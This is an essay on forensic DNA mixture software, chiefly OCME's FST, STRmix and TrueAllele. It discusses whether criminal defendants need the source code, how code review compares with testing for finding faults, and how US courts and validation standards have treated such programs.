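More data would do more to settle the question than either side's credentials. Comparing all 104 affected mixtures with all 1,246 of OCME's non-contributors would give almost 130,000 comparisons, more than four times as many as the paper reports. Adams and colleagues may have done something close to this, since they said in their abstract that they would report label changes for more than 100,000 non-contributor comparisons.

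## Whether defendants need the source code

The title of the 2019 paper refers to the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Matthews and colleagues want that right to include reviewing the source code of software that produces evidence, but whether it does is unsettled. According to Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, some people would have a program's developers testify, while others would give the defense the code or more opportunities to test the program.

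### Who has a reason to look for faults

The practical argument is about incentives. A laboratory that validates its own program wants to show that it works. An innocent defendant knows when the program has falsely included them, but nobody treats a defendant's complaint as a bug report. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, a follow-up by many of the same authors, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) ask whether anyone would investigate such a complaint or whether everyone would assume the defendant was guilty. Phone makers fix bugs because their customers complain. The customers for DNA software are crime laboratories, which may want to interpret more samples or close more cases, and a program can help with both even when its results are wrong.

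FST is their main example, but they simplify what happened. They write that OCME "fixed" a known defect by dropping the data that triggered it. OCME also restored code that a programmer had accidentally deleted. According to Chun, Buckleton testified in *Burrus* that the other changes, rather than the function that dropped the data, had probably fixed the problem. This makes OCME look less like a developer hiding a bug it couldn't fix. But if Buckleton is right, the function discarded data from about a quarter of the validation mixtures without solving the problem that prompted it.

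To change the incentives, Matthews and colleagues would start by having public agencies require openness when they buy software, or at least give vendors substantial credit for it. That could mean open source code and access to bug records, change logs, and the developer's own test plans and results. Developers or third parties could pay bounties to people who find faults. Programs should be able to process samples in batches, which many can't, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set common file formats and definitions for the main settings. Matthews and colleagues also want to stop terms of service and other legal restrictions from blocking outside tests for unequal effects on different groups, or publication of the results.

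Matthews and colleagues stop short of insisting that all public software be open source, because they doubt that the United States has the political will to require it. Most of the measures they list would help a defense team even without access to the source code.

### Three programs, one set of mixtures

The 2020 paper also recommends that laboratories regularly run real casework through more than one program. To show why, the authors ran OCME's validation mixtures through FST and two open-source programs used in Europe, LRmix and EuroForMix. They made about 1,200 comparisons with known contributors and about 336,000 with non-contributors, first with each program's default settings and then with LRmix and EuroForMix set up as much like FST as possible.

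On average, all three programs gave contributors LRs above 1 and non-contributors LRs below 1. But LRmix tended to give non-contributors lower LRs than FST did, and EuroForMix tended to give them higher ones. The differences were statistically significant with either set of settings, though with so many comparisons, even a tiny difference would probably be significant.

The F statistic, which compares the variation between the programs with the variation within each one, is more informative. It was above 8,000 with the default settings and below 100 after the authors matched them. So most of the disagreement seems to have come from settings such as the drop-out rate, rather than from how the developers wrote the programs.

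Those choices can greatly affect the result. The authors varied two settings in LRmix, the drop-out rate and theta, which adjusts for how genetically diverse a population is. Changing either one could move the average LR for real contributors from one side of 1 to the other. Without the source code, a defense lawyer can still ask which settings the analyst used and what the LR would have been with different ones. The lawyer can also question the verbal label given to the LR. Matthews testified in *Burrus* that a result could be "strong" on OCME's scale but "moderate" on the scale of SWGDAM, the FBI's working group on DNA methods.

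Matthews and colleagues also describe a real case in which the two leading commercial programs gave different results for a fingernail sample that a convicted man's lawyers hoped would help him. Both results favored excluding him, but TrueAllele's did so by a factor in the trillions and STRmix's by a factor of only 666, which the laboratory treated as uninformative.

### Testing a program or reading its code

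Buckleton and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on code review. They list 18 faults found in DNA programs after release, 14 of them in their own program, STRmix. In every case, someone first noticed an odd result or repeated a calculation a different way, and only then examined the code.

In one example from Buckleton and colleagues, STRmix gave a real contributor to a four-person mixture a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 60 billion billion, while EuroForMix gave about 0.02. The team traced much of the difference to one locus where EuroForMix was plainly wrong, and its developer then found the fault. EuroForMix's code was public, but Buckleton and colleagues write that they couldn't see the mistake even after being pointed to the right section. When they reran 3,198 comparisons with non-contributors on the corrected version, 718 of the LRs changed by a factor of more than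 1,000.

This is good evidence that publishing code doesn't guarantee anyone will find its faults. Two faults in Lab Retriever, another open-source program, also went unnoticed until someone tested it on the simplest possible case, a sample from one person with no drop-out or drop-in.

The list of known faults is weaker evidence about what a determined defense expert would find in the source code. Developers have tested these programs for years, while courts have usually refused to let outsiders read the code of the commercial ones, so testing was always likely to account for more of the known faults than code review. The EuroForMix example also supports the other side's proposals, because researchers found the fault by running the same mixtures through two programs. But laboratories using STRmix found five of its 14 faults, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the incentive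 argument, that customers have no interest in accuracy.

Abebe and colleagues, who want defendants to have more power to challenge software, agree that code review has limits. An expert can read the code to see whether a program carries out its intended model, but learns little about how often it is wrong without running it. They propose that the defense choose the kind of error to measure and test samples that resemble the evidence in the case. If a faint three-person DNA mixture links a defendant to a gun, the defense might measure how often the program falsely includes people in other faint three-person mixtures.

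The two sides disagree less about defendants' right to code review than about methods. Buckleton and colleagues write that defendants "unambiguously" should have access to code review. They object to the terms some defense experts ask for, such as working on the code at their own desks with no time limit and no penalty if it leaks. STRmix's developers require supervision and a non-disclosure agreement for code review, but they also give defense teams a working copy of the program for a renewable 60-day period.

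They also concede that a code reviewer could equally have found FST's CheckFrequencyForRemoval function, which the defense found through testing. Unlike the 18 faults, the function did what OCME meant it to do, and Buckleton testified in *Burrus* that it wasn't an error. Tests are good at catching a program that departs from its developer's intentions, but less suited to finding an undisclosed deliberate choice, especially if outsiders have no earlier results to compare.

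With pen B, the defense did have an earlier result, and the mismatch alerted them to a problem. But Hughes's homemade program had already produced mismatches that his team couldn't explain. Only the source code showed what FST was doing. Matthews and her co-authors also needed the code to build a version of FST without the function, so they could measure its effect. Caproni's 2016 order gave the defense both the program and its code, so the case doesn't show that either alone would have been enough.

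Adams also testified in *Burrus* that he had found FST's code using the same drop-out rate, 41 percent, for 6.25, 12.5 and 25 picograms of DNA at one locus in certain two-person mixtures, although smaller samples normally lose more alleles. He had not seen this shared rate described anywhere outside the code, including in the validation documents.

The floor may not have hurt the defendant in that case, James Burrus, whose disputed sample held 19 picograms. Buckleton estimated higher drop-out rates than FST had used, and with those rates LRmix gave an LR of 3.2 billion, compared with FST's 476 million. Still, a defense expert would want to know about the floor before deciding whether to challenge the result.

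### What the courts did with FST

New York judges admit a new scientific method only if the relevant scientists generally accept it as reliable, a rule known as the *Frye* test. Judges are supposed to assess how widely scientists accept the method and leave the choice between competing experts to the jury. Secrecy matters indirectly under this test because scientists can hardly accept a program they haven't been able to examine.

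Dwyer relied on that point in *Thompson*. On October 16, 2017, he excluded FST results in three unrelated gun cases because he found no new consensus since he excluded them in *Collins*. His 2019 opinion lists seven disputes among scientists from the earlier case. Two are about whether outsiders should have been able to assess the program, but none is about locus dropping, which the defense didn't discover until 2016.

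The secrecy argument was losing force by the time Dwyer's opinion came out, because Caproni had unsealed the code within days of his decision and it had been public for well over a year. But Dwyer explained the lack of outside research by noting that no other laboratory had ever used FST and that OCME had stopped using it for new cases. He also conceded that *Collins* had become "essentially a dead letter".

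In 2020, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled in *People v. Williams* that a trial judge had been wrong to admit FST evidence without a *Frye* hearing. According to Chun's summary, the court found that earlier rulings in FST's favor had relied too heavily on OCME's own validation and the DNA Subcommittee's approval. That reasoning is close to the paper's view that a developer's tests are not enough, but the court was applying the *Frye* test and did not decide whether FST would pass. In *State v. Rochat* (2022), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that FST failed the test, noting that only OCME had used or examined the program.

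The 2019 paper itself came before a judge in *Burrus*, where four of its authors worked on the defense side. Burrus was charged with a 1980 killing, and the prosecution wanted to use DNA from under the victim's fingernail. On cross-examination, Matthews agreed that the function favored neither side in the overall statistics from OCME's validation data.

Chun admitted the FST evidence in September 2023. He found the prosecution's experts more persuasive and held that the jury could consider the function when deciding how much weight to give the result. The function doesn't seem to have affected Burrus's LR. Buckleton had reviewed the laboratory's data and testified that no locus had triggered it.

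Letting the jury weigh the function is reasonable only if the defense knows about it. Burrus's lawyers could question witnesses about the 0.97 rule because a federal judge had ordered OCME to hand over the code in someone else's case. Defendants who faced FST results between 2011 and 2016 had the same right to cross-examine, but they wouldn't have known to ask about the rule.

Matthews and Adams also argued that FST should have met IEEE 1012, a general engineering standard. For software whose failures could be catastrophic, the standard calls for checks by people independent of the developers in technical work, management and funding. Chun replied that no forensic regulator requires this and that STRmix and TrueAllele don't meet the standard either. His reply addresses the legal question of what the field accepts, but it does little to answer Matthews's argument that the field should rely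 less on developers' assurances.

### The fight over TrueAllele

FST most clearly influenced *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey ruling that ordered access to TrueAllele's source code. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the court was also troubled by the developer's role in testing TrueAllele. The developer, Mark Perlin, had co-written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before the court, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

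*Pickett* remains unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of those 21, the California case *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), the court reasoned that the defense could already learn how the program worked from published articles and patents.

FST is a good counterexample to that reasoning, because OCME's published description of the software left out the function. Buckleton testified in *Burrus* that Mitchell had told him the passage about the function was lost during editing, which he found plausible. An accidental omission would be more innocent, but it would also strengthen the case for seeing the code, because even an honest summary can leave out a rule that changes results.

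This argument depends on the discovery that Adams and his colleagues made under the 2016 order, not on the measurements in the 2019 paper. Buckleton and colleagues recount that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used the same discovery in a 2021 brief urging independent code review. Cen and colleagues write that FST's design choice was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. That claim is too strong, given the mixed results for innocent people and Matthews's own concession in *Burrus*.

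Buckleton and colleagues cite the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2019 as one of the calls for independent code review. Mark Takano sponsored the bill in the House, but it did not become law.

### Standards as a substitute for access

When courts refuse access to code, they have to rely more on the laboratories' own validation studies. Much more is at stake than with FST because STRmix is so widely used. By March 2025, according to its developers, 91 laboratories in the United States were using the program, and it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

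*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined how much assurance validation studies provide. It compared five public validation reports with ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board. All five could be read as meeting the standard's formal requirements, but all fell short of its aims.

The standard is meant to make laboratories find out where a program fails and restrict its use accordingly. The five reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The authors blame the standard's wording, which requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain issues and so lets them comply with little or no testing.

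Krane and Adams are among the authors, so the critique comes partly from people who challenge DNA evidence professionally. Five reports are also too few to show what most laboratories do. But the missing limits matter in court. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. If a report sets no range, the defense can't make that argument. In another case, *Anderson*, the court treated a program's compliance with standards, including ASB's, as a reason to admit its results.

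Cen and colleagues suggest that courts could, to some extent, accept one kind of access in place of another. A company that wants to protect its code might instead provide a working copy, user records and enough computing power to run thousands of tests. This could be more useful than the code for measuring error rates. In a case like FST, the defense would also need a record of what the developer had changed and when. Adams testified that he had never seen a version-control log for the program. To measure what the function did, the defense would have needed OCME to supply a second version of FST with the function turned off.
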